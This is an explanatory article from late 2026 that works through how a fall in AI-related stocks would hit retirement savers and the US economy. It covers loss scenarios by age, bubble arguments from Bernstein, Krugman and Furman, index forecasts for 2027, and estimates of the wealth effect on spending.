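Australian employers must pay part of each worker's wages into a retirement fund, and workers bear the gains and losses, much as in a 401(k). One of the largest of these funds, Australian Retirement Trust, manages about $260 billion. In early October it held a smaller proportion of US shares than the global benchmark index, as did Canada's La Caisse, which manages $388 billion, and Britain's £45 billion People's Pension, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed by the Chinese financial site JRJ on October 5, the day before the US record. The funds worried that a global index, which is supposed to spread money across countries and industries, was putting more and more of it into the same few companies, though they had not turned against AI.

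Until then, holding back from AI shares had been costly. Over roughly the previous two years, the AI-related shares that Bloomberg's research arm tracks worldwide had beaten the wider market by 11 percentage points a year. Kari Vatanen of Elo, a Finnish pension insurer, acknowledged that limiting AI investments to diversify could hurt returns if the boom lasted several more years. A fund that sold its AI shares in 2024 could still be behind one that kept them, even after the November sell-off.

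### What a saver would lose

A saver's loss from a fall in AI shares depends on three numbers:

loss as a share of savings = part in shares × AI weight × fall in AI shares

If AI shares make up 40 percent of savers' shareholdings and fall by 40 percent, a 30-year-old with 90 percent of her savings in shares loses 14.4 percent of her savings (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). A 63-year-old with 50 percent in shares loses 8 percent.

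The AI weight of 40 percent matches a Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by Wallstreetcn, for companies involved in AI infrastructure, including chipmakers and the large cloud companies. If we count only the seven companies on Furman's narrower list, which make up about a quarter of the market, the two losses would be 9 and 5 percent. A 40 percent fall across all AI shares would be considerably worse than anything in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia lost 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, but Meta and Alphabet lost about 24 percent each, according to *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026).

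The formula assumes that all other shares stay where they are, which they rarely do. Adding them gives:

loss = part in shares × (AI weight × fall in AI shares + non-AI weight × fall in other shares)

The second term is needed because gains in other shares can offset losses in AI stocks. In October, the fall in AI stocks alone would have cost the 30-year-old nearly 5 percent of her savings, but the 8 percent gain in other shares made up for most of it.

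Shares outside AI added to the losses on November 5. Every sector of the S&P 500 was down that afternoon, and JPMorgan and Boeing had each lost about 4 percent, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Baker (2026) expects other shares to fall in a full crash too. After the internet bubble of the 1990s, the Nasdaq lost almost 80 percent and the S&P 500 about 50 percent, and even General Motors and McDonald's took large losses.

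The table assumes an AI weight of 40 percent and leaves bond prices unchanged.

| Fall in AI shares | Other shares | Loss at 30 (90% in shares) | Loss at 63 (50% in shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | rise 8% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| 40% | no change | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| 40% | fall 10% | 19.8% | 11.0% |
| 40% | fall 20% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| 50% | fall 50% | 45.0% | 25.0% |

The last row shows the whole index falling by half. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study, examines the same fall as the worst of three scenarios. The S&P 500 has fallen more than 25 percent five times since the mid-twentieth century.

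If both savers had all their shares in an S&P 500 fund, the actual fall from October 6 to November 20 cost the younger one about 10.4 percent and the older one 5.8 percent. By December 4 those losses had shrunk to about 6.0 and 3.3 percent.

The same arithmetic works for a saver in Australia or Britain. Suppose 70 percent of her savings are in a world index fund, two-thirds of the fund is in US companies, and AI companies make up 40 percent of those US holdings. A 40 percent fall in US AI shares then reduces her savings by about 7.5 percent. Asian chipmakers would add to the loss, while a large holding of Australian banks or British oil companies would reduce it.

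Older savers usually have much more money at stake, so a smaller percentage loss can cost them more dollars. If the 30-year-old has $40,000, a 14.4 percent loss is $5,760, perhaps a year of contributions, and she has more than three decades of paychecks ahead of her. If the 63-year-old has $500,000, her 8 percent loss is $40,000.

### Who owns the shares

About 62 percent of US adults told Gallup in 2025 that they owned stock, directly or through a retirement account. But the richest 10 percent of households own roughly 88 percent of stocks and mutual funds, according to Federal Reserve data that Carbonaro cites. The average household in the richest 10 percent therefore owns about 66 times as much as the average household in the other 90 percent.

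The 88 percent figure somewhat understates how many people a crash would affect, because the Federal Reserve puts 401(k)s and traditional pensions in a separate category, and ordinary households own a larger portion of those. Still, the dollar losses would fall mostly on people who could afford them, though most adults would have something to lose. The 38 percent who own no stock would lose nothing directly, but some of them could lose their jobs as a result of a crash.

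Share ownership also rises with age, since people save for decades and inherit late in life. Households headed by someone over 55 hold well over half of the shares that US households own. Fidelity had a record 769,000 customers with at least $1 million in their 401(k)s in June, and their average age was 58, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A crash in 2026 or 2027 would hit many of the largest accounts just before their owners start spending from them.

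*US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk* (Randall, 2026) gives a much larger figure, based on data from the insurer Allianz. Baker puts the entire US stock market at around $80 trillion and AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion. A 40 percent fall in $25 trillion of AI shares would wipe out $10 trillion, and pension funds, foreigners and other institutions would bear part of that loss. For households to lose $27 trillion on shares, the rest of the market would also have to fall a long way.

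### Retiring in the year of a crash

Financial advisers often tell worried savers that a loss on paper harms only those who have to sell. This is largely true for a 30-year-old, who may even gain from a crash if prices recover, because her contributions buy more shares while prices are low. Someone who has just retired is in a harder position because she has to live on her savings and may have to sell shares before prices recover.

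Suppose the 63-year-old retires with $500,000, plans to spend $25,000 of it a year, and then the 14 percent loss in the table's fourth row cuts her savings to $430,000. If prices recover fully within a year, the $25,000 she withdrew at the bottom would have grown back to about $29,100, so she loses about $4,100 by selling then. If prices stay low for five years and then recover, she makes five such withdrawals and loses about $20,000, or 4 percent of her original savings. Advisers call this sequence-of-returns risk. The same gains and losses leave a retiree poorer if the losses come early. These sums leave out interest and dividends.

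By this calculation, the reply that losses are only on paper holds up well even for a new retiree, if the market recovers. The economist Kotlikoff (2026) objects in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* that nobody can guarantee a rebound within a saver's lifetime. Some past recoveries were slow. The S&P 500 passed its 2000 peak in 2007, fell again, and rose above it for good only in 2013. Someone who retired at 63 when Japan's Nikkei index peaked in 1989 would have been 97 when it regained that record 34 years later.

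A retiree can also avoid selling shares for some time by spending her bonds first. If half of her $500,000 is in bonds, that half covers ten years of withdrawals at $25,000 a year. But if all her money is in one target-date fund, she would have to rearrange her holdings first, because each withdrawal sells some of everything the fund owns, including shares.

Defenders of index investing also point to earlier gains. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the S&P 500 rose just over 50 percent in the five years to late November. If AI shares then fell 40 percent and other shares 10 percent, the index would drop 22 percent and still be about 17 percent higher than five years earlier. Inflation would have cancelled out most or all of that gain, though dividends would have added some return. The seven companies on Furman's list had more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch, so even after a 40 percent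 fall they would be worth about 80 percent more than at that launch.

Someone who has saved since the 1990s would still have much more after such a fall than if she had kept her money in a bank. But if she decided to retire because of her October balance, her plan already relies on those earlier gains. In the example, the fall raises her yearly spending from 5 percent of her savings to 5.8 percent, which noticeably increases the chance that she outlives her money. People who started saving recently have no earlier gains to offset their losses.

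Bonds did cushion the November fall. On November 5 investors bought Treasuries for safety and pushed the ten-year yield to its lowest level since September 9, according to Almazora. When yields fall, existing bonds that pay the older, higher rates become more valuable. The drop in the ten-year yield between October 6 and November 20 was enough to raise the price of a ten-year Treasury by nearly 3 percent. If the 63-year-old had the other half of her savings in such bonds, she gained about 1.4 percent of her total savings on them, against the 5.8 percent she lost on shares. Real bond funds own many shorter bonds and some company debt, so most savers gained less from their bonds.

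That protection is not reliable. In 2022, when interest rates rose quickly, US shares and bonds both lost more than 10 percent, so retirees with half their money in each did badly. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley's wealth management business argues, according to Wallstreetcn, that stubborn inflation has repeatedly undermined the usual mix of shares and bonds, and that AI is making company debt move more closely with shares. AI-related borrowers issued nearly half of new investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to the investment firm Apollo. Bond funds' overall exposure is much lower because they also own many older bonds and a lot of government debt. A new retiree would probably do best in a crash caused by disappointing AI profits, since interest rates would then tend to fall, and worst in one caused by rising rates.

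### Did savers sell in November?

Falling prices do not show whether retirement savers sold their shares, because every share sold has a buyer. About 96 percent of Fidelity's 401(k) savers kept their savings rate the same or raised it in the third quarter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But that quarter ended on September 30, six days before the market's record. Fidelity published the figure in the week after the November low, so it is easy to mistake for evidence of calm during the sell-off. The figure also measures only contributions, and a saver can keep contributing while moving existing money from shares to bonds.

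Past behavior suggests that most savers did nothing in response to the sell-off. Firms that administer 401(k)s found that only a small minority of savers moved money between funds in the crashes of 2008 and early 2020. Target-date funds make inaction even more likely. These funds normally buy more shares after share prices fall, to restore their target mix.

Large pension funds were more active. By mid-November AI stocks had lost $6 trillion and pension funds were checking their exposure, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). Florida's $233 billion pension fund moved $3.4 billion from shares to bonds and similar investments because it feared depending too much on a handful of AI companies, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Florida’s pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears*. This was a modest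 shift of about 1.5 percent of the fund, which still owns many AI shares.

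## Whether AI shares are a bubble and how far they could fall

The losses above for a 30-year-old and a 63-year-old mostly assume that AI shares fall by 40 percent. The likelihood of such a fall depends largely on whether the shares were in a bubble, meaning they were priced well above what the companies' likely future profits could justify.

A steep rise in prices is not enough to make a bubble under this definition, because expected profits may have risen just as steeply. A crash is not enough either. If a court unexpectedly strikes down a drugmaker's main patent, its shares may halve in a day, even though the old price was reasonable given what investors knew then. A technology can also succeed while its shares are in a bubble. The internet changed daily life about as much as its enthusiasts had hoped in 1999, but the Nasdaq still lost almost 80 percent of its value.

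Bubbles are hard to identify beforehand because whether a share is overpriced depends on the company's future profits, which can only be guessed. Two sensible people can easily differ by a factor of three on what a company will earn in 2030. A bubble would also end once everybody agreed it existed. Ryan Cummings, an economist who thinks a bubble much more likely than not, told Tech Policy Press that the market would react quickly to such agreement.

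People who call a bubble can look wrong for years. In April 2017, Furman called the carmaker Tesla a bubble when its market value passed those of Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. The shares have risen about 2,000 percent since then, so they would have to fall 95 percent to return to the price he found insane. Furman told this story on November 12, 2026, in a conversation with the economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*.

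People have been giving such warnings about AI shares for a long time. Bernstein and Cummings published theirs in the New York Times in October 2025. That month, more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought AI stocks were in a bubble, according to Connecticut Public's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?* (2025). The S&P 500 was at about 6,650 then, and even at its low on November 20, 2026, it was about 4 percent higher.

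### How expected growth sets a share's price

Analysts usually judge a share's price by its price-to-earnings ratio, the price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A share that costs $200 and earns $10 a year has a ratio of 20. Analysts use either the past year's profit or their forecast for the coming year. If profits are growing, the forecast gives a lower ratio, so comparing a forecast ratio for 2026 with a past-profit ratio for 2000 makes shares in 2026 look cheaper than they were.

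A high ratio can be reasonable for a company whose profits will grow quickly. Suppose a company earns $10 a share and pays no dividends, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. They expect profits to grow 20 percent a year for five years, after which the shares should sell for 20 times profits. The profit would then be $24.88 a share and the price $498. To earn 10 percent a year, investors can pay $309 today, or about 31 times current profits. The table shows how that price changes if they expect less.

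| Expected growth | Profit in five years | Ratio in five years | Price in five years | Justified price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | $24.88 | 20 | $498 | $309 |
| 10% a year | $16.11 | 20 | $322 | $200 |
| 10% a year | $16.11 | 15 | $242 | $150 |

Cutting expected profit growth from 20 to 10 percent a year lowers the justified share price by 35 percent, although profits still rise by 61 percent over the five years. If investors also decide that a slower-growing company is worth only 15 times its profits at the end of that period, the price halves.

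Whether $309 was a bubble price depends on what investors could reasonably have expected when they paid it. If 20 percent growth was a sensible forecast that turned out wrong, they were unlucky. If the sensible forecast was 10 percent, they paid $309 for something worth $200. The price chart looks the same in both cases, which is one reason people still argue about some bubbles decades later.

### Are prices high relative to profits?

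The case for an AI bubble usually starts with how much investors were paying for shares. *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026) uses the "Buffett indicator", the total market value of US stocks divided by GDP. At the end of September it was well above its level at the dot-com peak, and AI companies had caused most of the recent rise. Baker's figure of about $80 trillion for the stock market and a GDP of nearly $34 trillion give a ratio of about 2.4, compared with about 1.4 in 2000.

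Price-to-earnings ratios are much less alarming. Deutsche Bank expects the companies in the S&P 500 to earn $430 per index share in 2027, up 19 percent, which implies about $361 for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026). At its October record, the index cost about 22 times 2026 profits and 18 times the profits forecast for 2027. By December 4, those ratios had fallen to about 20 and 17. In March 2000, investors paid around 25 times the coming year's forecast profits. Strategists in a Reuters poll after the sell-off also noted that valuations were below their five-year and ten-year averages, according to 中财网's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026).

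The contrast with 2000 is greater for technology shares, though the figures are older. An undated article on The Wealth Advisor puts the Nasdaq 100 at 26 times projected profits, compared with more than 80 at the height of the dot-com bubble. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found in an undated briefing that technology shares had outperformed the rest of the market by less than they had before 2000.

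Both measures can be right, because they are connected:

market value / GDP = (market value / profits) × (profits / GDP)

Investors paid less per dollar of profit in 2026 than in 2000, but profits were much larger relative to the economy. So the high Buffett indicator (the stock market's total value divided by GDP) is a warning only if those profits are unlikely to last. US companies also earn a lot abroad, which raises their market value without adding much to US GDP.

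Some of the profits may well not last, because AI investment itself accounts for a large part of recent profit growth. A low price-to-earnings ratio can be misleading when profits are at a temporary high. A chipmaker whose shares cost $200 and earn $20 in a boom looks cheap at 10 times profits. If the profit drops to $8 once customers have filled their data centers, the same price is 25 times profits. The S&P 500 as a whole has a milder version of this problem. If its profits fell 10 percent in 2027 instead of rising 19 percent, and investors still paid 17 times profits, the index would fall to about 5,500, or 24 percent below its December 4 close.

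Prices relative to profits therefore do not show a bubble like the one in 2000, but the market depends on a profit forecast, much of which depends on AI spending.

### Can AI revenue repay the spending?

Bernstein's main argument rests on the gap between what AI companies spend and what their customers pay. The industry has invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans about $6 trillion through 2030, by Bernstein's figures in Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’* (2026). Its revenue is just under $300 billion a year, and Bernstein thinks it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending.

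A rough calculation makes the lower end of that range believable. If the $6 trillion buys chips and buildings that last six years on average, they lose $1 trillion in value each year. At any time the partly worn equipment is still worth about $3 trillion, so investors who want a 10 percent annual return need another $300 billion a year. That brings the total to $1.3 trillion a year, before the cost of electricity, staff and training new models. Longer-lasting chips would lower the figure, and faster progress in chip design would raise it by making old chips obsolete sooner.

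Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics found a similar gap. Redwood calculated that yearly AI revenue from external customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030, according to Ma (2026) in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. Tenfold growth in four years is 78 percent a year. Growing from $300 billion to just the bottom of Bernstein's range would take about 61 percent a year. Spending would also continue after 2030. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

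The counterargument is that AI revenue is real and has been growing very fast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that the companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and already made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Most businesses were using AI lightly or not at all, which leaves a lot of room for growth. $2 trillion to $3 trillion is only about 2 percent of the world's yearly output, and customers could afford that if AI does a modest part of the work employers now pay people to do.

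Redwood accepts this is possible but says it would require a much faster and more severe disruption of businesses and jobs than anything so far. The Federal Reserve paper supports that caution. It found only small effects on jobs and productivity up to June, when most of its analysis was done. Reports in early December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown in two months also cast doubt on whether growth can reach the required rate of 60 to 80 percent. But two months at one company are weak evidence about growth over four years, especially if customers were moving to its competitors.

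The companies can also close the gap by spending less, and Redwood expects their investment to fall in 2028. Cutting planned spending would reduce the amount they need to earn back, but Nvidia would lose the orders.

### Who would keep the profits?

Even $3 trillion of revenue would not justify AI companies' share prices if competition forced them to sell their products at cost. In his November 23 article, Krugman accepts for the sake of argument that AI will speed up growth and shift income from workers to owners, but asks why today's AI companies should be the ones to benefit. Microsoft and Google earned large profits for decades because customers found it hard to leave or had nowhere better to go. AI developers, however, face cheap competition, including from Chinese models that anyone can download and that perform nearly as well. Krugman thinks some companies that investors treat as future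 Microsofts may turn out like WorldCom, a dot-com-era telecommunications giant that went bankrupt.

Furman made the same point from the customer's side. If a user tells Anthropic's Claude that the bills are too high, it will suggest ChatGPT and prepare a file for the move. Sellers also gain less from better models once the old ones are good enough. Furman compared them to cars whose top speed rises from 200 to 1,000 miles an hour, which matters to few people other than racing drivers.

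Furman countered this with what he called "small probabilities of infinity". A company that will probably disappoint may still be worth its price if it has some chance of dominating the world economy. Anthropic's market value was $1.58 trillion on December 3. A 95 percent chance that the company was really worth $500 billion and a 5 percent chance that it was worth $22 trillion would justify that price.

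The arithmetic in this argument is sound, but it proves very little because nobody can measure whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.5 percent. At 0.5 percent, the company would have to be worth more than $200 trillion if it succeeded. The argument also works poorly for AI stocks as a group. At most one developer can take over everything, so the chances investors give to rival companies have to add up to no more than 100 percent.

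### Sales that depend on other AI companies

Some AI companies' revenue comes from other AI companies, sometimes with money the seller provided. Bernstein worried that such circular financing could make a bust worse. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer pays $10 billion to rent computing power from a cloud company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker now reports $10 billion of sales and perhaps $6 billion of profit. If investors expect that profit to recur and value the chipmaker at 20 times earnings, its market value rises by $120 billion, although no customer outside the circle has bought anything.

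Suppliers have long helped customers pay for large purchases, and aircraft makers do it routinely. Such financing is harmless if the AI developer later earns enough from outside customers. It also matters less when the buyer has plenty of its own money. Bernstein and Krugman both noted that established companies such as Amazon and Meta do much of the AI spending, and that they at first paid for most of it with cash from their other businesses.

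This reply is weaker now than in 2025 because the big cloud companies' own cash no longer covers their investment. Bernstein named borrowing as a worry that had been largely absent a year earlier. *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* (卞, 2026) reports that Joachim Klement, a strategist at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, said in early October that these companies' borrowing costs were rising quickly. Nvidia's sales therefore increasingly depend on whether lenders and shareholders will keep funding its customers' chip purchases.

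### What Bernstein, Krugman and Furman concluded

On November 12, the three economists drew different conclusions from largely the same facts. Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble", but stressed that this was speculation and that AI was likely to raise productivity a lot, perhaps enough to transform the economy. Bernstein had partly acted on this view and owned no SpaceX shares.

Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI shares were a bubble. He saw the scale of the spending as a reason for suspicion, because the biggest spenders in the dot-com boom captured little of the gain from a technology that really was important. But he did not see the popular mania of earlier bubbles, such as bars showing financial news instead of sports in the late 1990s, or television shows about flipping houses before 2008. The lack of mania seems weaker evidence against a bubble now than it would have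 been then, because millions of savers buy AI shares every payday through automatic enrollment and index funds, whether or not they are enthusiastic about them.

Furman said he took different sides of the argument on different days. He would not be surprised by a bubble, but after Tesla he did not trust his own analysis enough to act on it. Nearly all his financial assets were in a global share fund. He described this as an implicit bet that there was no bubble, though such a fund is also the natural choice for someone with no opinion.

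Eleven days later, Krugman had come to think AI shares were a bubble, though he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier. His article appeared on Monday, November 23, after the S&P 500's worst week of the sell-off, and AI shares jumped that day. Its arguments about GDP and competition would have applied just as well on November 12, so the main change was the price. A falling price shows that investors have become more pessimistic, but it doesn't show that they were unreasonable before.

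Bernstein's position seems the best supported of the three, mainly because of the revenue gap. But it is only probable, since a few more years of very fast revenue growth would close much of it.

### Furman's scenarios for a burst bubble

In *How far could stocks fall*, a post of November 15, Furman estimated how far the S&P 500 would fall if AI turned out to be a bubble about to burst. The base case was a fall of 25 percent, the more pessimistic case 35 percent, and the worst case, which Furman considered very unlikely, 50 percent, according to 每经网's *前白宫经济顾问警告：若AI泡沫破裂，标普500或下跌25%* (2026). Furman again declined to say that there was a bubble, and cited smartphones and jet aircraft as technologies that had not turned out to be bubbles.

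每经网 gives the percentages without a starting level, so the table uses 7,561.67, the S&P 500's close on November 13, the last trading day before the post. Starting from the October record would make each level about 3 percent higher. The last column assumes that AI shares make up 40 percent of the index and that all other shares fall 20 percent.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Resulting level | Multiple of 2026 profits | Fall in AI shares needed |
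|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 5,670 | 16 | 33% |
| 35% | about 4,920 | 14 | 58% |
| 50% | about 3,780 | 10 | 95% |

Furman's first two cases do not require anything extraordinary. Nvidia's shares fell by almost half between October 6 and November 20. If the index fell to 15 times 2026 profits, it would stand at about 5,400. That is between the levels in those two cases and close to the level implied by the 30 percent fall that Dario Perkins of the consultancy TS Lombard assumed in October.

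The figures support Furman's view that a 50 percent fall in the index is very unlikely. If AI shares lost 80 percent, as much as the Nasdaq did after 2000, all other shares would still have to lose 30 percent on average for the index to halve. The index would then trade at about 10 times 2026 profits, roughly the same multiple of forecast profits as at the bottom of the 2008 crisis. Prices were also higher relative to profits in 2000, so they had further to fall.

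Still, the S&P 500 has lost about half its value twice since 2000. The second time, from 2007 to 2009, most companies had nothing to do with the problem in housing, but the banks' troubles dragged them down too. Profits would also fall in a deep slump, and if they dropped by a third, an index level of 3,780 would be nearly 16 times profits, which is not a panic price. The worst case therefore becomes much more plausible if trouble at AI companies spreads to lenders and the rest of the economy.

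### Forecasts for the end of 2027

Furman's scenarios described how far stocks would fall if there were a bubble about to burst, whereas Capital Economics made an unconditional forecast. In a note of November 6, Redwood predicted that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 12 percent below its level when the note was written and 17 percent below its October peak of 7,818.93. That implies a fall to about 6,490 from about 7,370, which is close to where the index closed on November 5.

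Redwood's forecast of a 17 percent fall can be gloomier than Furman's figure of 25 percent. If someone sees a 50 percent chance of a bubble that takes 25 percent off the index and a 50 percent chance of an ordinary year in which it gains 8 percent, their average expectation is a fall of 8.5 percent, which is half of Redwood's figure.

Redwood's forecast rests on the gap between AI spending and revenue. Hyperscalers will spend about $800 billion in 2026, double the previous year's amount, and perhaps $1 trillion or more in 2027. Redwood expects that revenue will not catch up, so AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by around 10 percent in 2028. It expects share prices to drop earlier, as investors anticipate this, with considerably larger losses in technology-heavy indexes than in the S&P 500, but it does not expect investment to collapse abruptly. By November 20 the S&P 500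 had fallen 11.6 percent from its peak, about two-thirds of the forecast decline. It would have to lose another 11 percent from its December 4 close to reach the forecast low.

Other forecasters disagree very widely. The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2027 as changes from the October record and from the December 4 level.

| Forecast | Date | S&P 500 | From record | From December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
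| Klement, Panmure Liberum | early October | 5,000 | −36% | −31% |
| Redwood, Capital Economics | November 6 | about 6,490 | −17% | −11% |
| Reuters poll, median of 42 | November 25 | 8,150 | +4% | +12% |
| Deutsche Bank | November 27 | 9,000 | +15% | +23% |

The most optimistic forecast came from a chief investment officer who expected the index to reach 10,000 in 2027, twice Klement's figure. *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) reported this forecast the day after the November low.

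Such forecasts can change quickly. In mid-September Klement expected the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 8,300, but about three weeks later he forecast 5,000 because his view of inflation and borrowing costs had changed. He also admitted that his warning might be too early and advised clients to prepare for a crash but not to sell yet. That same week, the investor Michael Novogratz called AI the biggest bubble of our lifetimes but still recommended that people take part in it.

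The Reuters median deserves some skepticism too, because Wall Street strategists as a group forecast gains in nearly every year, including those that end badly. They now assume that profits will grow 16.4 percent in 2027 and that the economy will avoid a recession. For Deutsche Bank's forecast of 9,000 to come true, investors would have to pay about 21 times the profits the bank expects for 2027, up from 17 times in early December. While the bank's stock strategists were forecasting that gain, its credit team was advising clients to hold less than usual in chipmakers, neoclouds and data-center debt.

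## How falling shares and lower AI investment would affect the economy

If the S&P 500 fell by a quarter or more, people who own no shares could still lose their jobs. Shareholders who felt poorer would spend less in shops, restaurants and hotels. AI companies would find it harder to raise money, so they would order fewer chips and put up fewer buildings. Economists have estimated both effects, but their estimates of the fall in shareholders' spending differ by a factor of three or more.

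### From share prices to household spending

The wealth effect is the amount by which households change their spending when their wealth changes. Economists state it in cents per dollar:

change in yearly spending = wealth effect × change in wealth

If the wealth effect is 3 cents on the dollar, a couple whose shares lose $100,000 spend $3,000 less each year. The figure is small because people tend to spread a gain or loss over many years. A couple who expect to live another 33 years and spread the loss evenly would also cut their spending by about $3,000 a year. They could do this without selling any shares, for example by putting off buying a new car.

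*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026) gives two more reasons why share prices affect spending. Households made wealthier by rising share prices can borrow more easily and feel less need to save for emergencies. Both effects reverse when prices fall.

Baker (2026) makes the simplest case for a recession in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*. Baker assumes that the US stock market loses 30 percent of its value, or about $24 trillion. If households cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending falls by $720 billion a year, a little over 2 percent of GDP. Baker thinks that a cut of this size, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession.

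The result is proportional to the wealth effect. Bigot and Espic estimate the effect at about 2.7 cents, according to economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Furman argued on November 17 that it had shrunk to 1 cent since the pandemic. Ma (2025) reported that the research firm Oxford Economics put it at 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. The table applies each figure to Baker's $24 trillion.

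| Wealth effect | Estimate from | Cut in yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Oxford Economics | $1,200 billion | 3.6% |
| 3 cents | Baker | $720 billion | 2.1% |
| 2.7 cents | Bigot and Espic | $650 billion | 1.9% |
| 1 cent | Furman | $240 billion | 0.7% |

US households would probably lose somewhat less than the full $24 trillion, because foreign investors own a little under a fifth of US shares. Excluding their losses lowers Baker's $720 billion to about $600 billion. Retirees with traditional pensions also have little reason to spend less when their pension fund's shares fall, because their checks stay the same. But Americans own many foreign shares, which would probably fall too.

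The losses so far are much smaller than in Baker's case. Two days after the crash of November 5, Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) estimated the effect of a $3 trillion loss, using a wealth effect of 2.6 cents less spending for each dollar lost. That would cut spending by about $80 billion, or 0.4 percent of the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend in a year. By December 4 the S&P 500 was 6.7 percent below its record. A fall of the same percentage across the whole market would be a loss of about $5.4 trillion, which would reduce spending by $140 billion at the same rate.

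Even that may be too much, because the S&P 500 was still up 6.6 percent for the year, and savers who check only their annual statements would see a gain. Prices would have to stay low for a while before most households noticed they had become poorer. Chinn worried more about a lasting change in the trend. Households have become used to large gains, and spending would fall much more if those gains stopped too.

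### How economists measure the wealth effect

Share prices and spending often rise together because both respond to expectations about the economy. If people learn that the economy will do well next year, they buy shares, and they also spend more because they expect raises. A simple comparison of the two will therefore overstate the wealth effect, which is the extra spending caused by the rise in share prices itself.

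Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, whose research Baker cites for the 3 cents, avoided this problem by comparing US counties whose residents own many shares with counties whose residents own few. News about the national economy affects both groups, but a rise in share prices adds much more wealth in the first. Employment there grew faster at businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not at factories that sell to the whole country. From the extra jobs, the economists estimated that spending rises by 3.2 cents for each dollar of added share wealth.

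A 2020 study by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi, which used Swedish records of the shares each family owned, also supports a figure of about 3 cents of spending for each dollar gained. Bloomberg later applied that figure to the United States, but it describes wealthier households. Families in the poorer half of the population spent about 23 cents.

Bigot and Espic instead used national totals to estimate how quarterly growth in US consumption depends on income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500. They also accounted for spending's tendency to return to its long-term relationship with income and wealth, treating the wealth of the richest 20 percent of households separately from everyone else's. They estimated that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent growth in consumption in 2025.

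That result assumes that households have responded to wealth since the pandemic as they did before it. Bigot and Espic estimated the equation on data from 1990 to 2019 and applied it to 2025. If households have responded less to share prices since 2020, as Furman believes, the equation would still attribute half of the growth to wealth. Half of the 2.1 percent growth is roughly $220 billion, which corresponds to about $8 trillion of new wealth if households spend 2.7 cents per dollar of it. At 1 cent per dollar, the same $8 trillion would account for less than a fifth of the growth.

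### Is the effect getting stronger or weaker?

Published estimates seem to contradict each other on whether the wealth effect has weakened. Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran found that it fell from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019, according to Econbrowser. Mitra and Rapach found in an Atlanta Fed study that consumption had become more responsive to the stock market over time.

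Beach and colleagues attribute the fall in spending per extra dollar of wealth to the growing concentration of wealth. For example, if rich households spend 2 cents of each extra dollar and all others spend 8 cents, the average is 3.2 cents when the rich own 80 percent of shares. If the rich own 90 percent, the average drops to 2.6 cents, even though neither group has changed its spending habits.

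A given percentage fall in US share prices would now reduce spending by a larger share of GDP than in 2000, even though households cut spending by less for each dollar of wealth they lose. This is because US shares were worth about 1.4 times GDP in 2000 and about 2.4 times GDP in 2026. A 10 percent fall would therefore have erased wealth equal to 14 percent of GDP in 2000, compared with 24 percent in 2026. If households cut spending by 3.4 cents for each dollar lost, the fall in 2000 would have reduced spending by 0.48 percent of GDP. At 2.6 cents per dollar, the fall in 2026 would reduce it by 0.62 percent.

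Shares and mutual funds make up 31 percent of US households' net worth, up from 26 percent in 2000, according to Econbrowser. In France, Bigot and Espic note, shares make up only 15 percent of household wealth before debts, and many of them are stakes in private businesses that have no daily price. A similar crash would therefore reduce spending much less in France than in the United States.

### Furman's evidence for 1 cent and Baker's reply

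According to Baker, Furman's argument starts from the observation that consumption does not make up an especially large part of GDP, even though share prices have risen enormously since the pandemic.

A rough calculation casts doubt on the 3-cent estimate. About $9 trillion of the S&P 500's gain of almost $32 trillion since the launch of ChatGPT only kept pace with the growth of the economy. At 3 cents per dollar, the remaining $23 trillion should have raised yearly consumption by about $690 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. Yet consumption, at $22.5 trillion, is about 67 percent of GDP, almost exactly the same share as in 2019. At 1 cent, the expected rise would be only 0.7 percent of GDP, which other changes in the economy could easily hide. Oxford Economics' estimate of 5 cents is the hardest to believe, because it implies a rise of more than 3 percent of GDP.

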